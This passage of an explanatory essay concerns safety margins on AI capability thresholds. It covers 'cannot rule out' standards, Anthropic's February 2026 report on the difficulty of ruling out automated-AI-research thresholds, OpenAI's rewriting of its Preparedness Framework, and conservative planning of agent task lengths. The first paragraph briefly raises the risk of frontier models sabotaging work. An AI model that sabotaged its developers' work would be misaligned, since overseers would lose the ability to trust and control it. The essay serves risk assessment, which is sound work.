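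Unlike a fixed number, a "cannot rule out" standard adapts to uncertainty, because developers have to act earlier when their tests are weaker. However, it depends on people admitting that their tests are weak. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore already promised a separate report on the risk of sabotage for new frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

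The thresholds can also become outdated. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Even a carefully calculated margin offers little protection if the threshold above it is badly placed.

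Unlike the engineers who added a margin to a damaged ship's old reachable set, AI developers have no known limit on how much the next model or harness will change what an agent can attain, so their margins can't guarantee that an estimate covers everything the agent can do. A rough margin still seems better than none, since a company that sets no margin is in effect assuming that nothing will improve before the next test.

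Someone who uses the same evaluations to choose an agent's goal needs a margin in the other direction, because the goal should come from an inner estimate, which includes only what the agent can attain. If an agent could handle 10-hour tasks before its last update, its owner might plan for 7-hour tasks until new trials confirm that it can still handle 10-hour ones.
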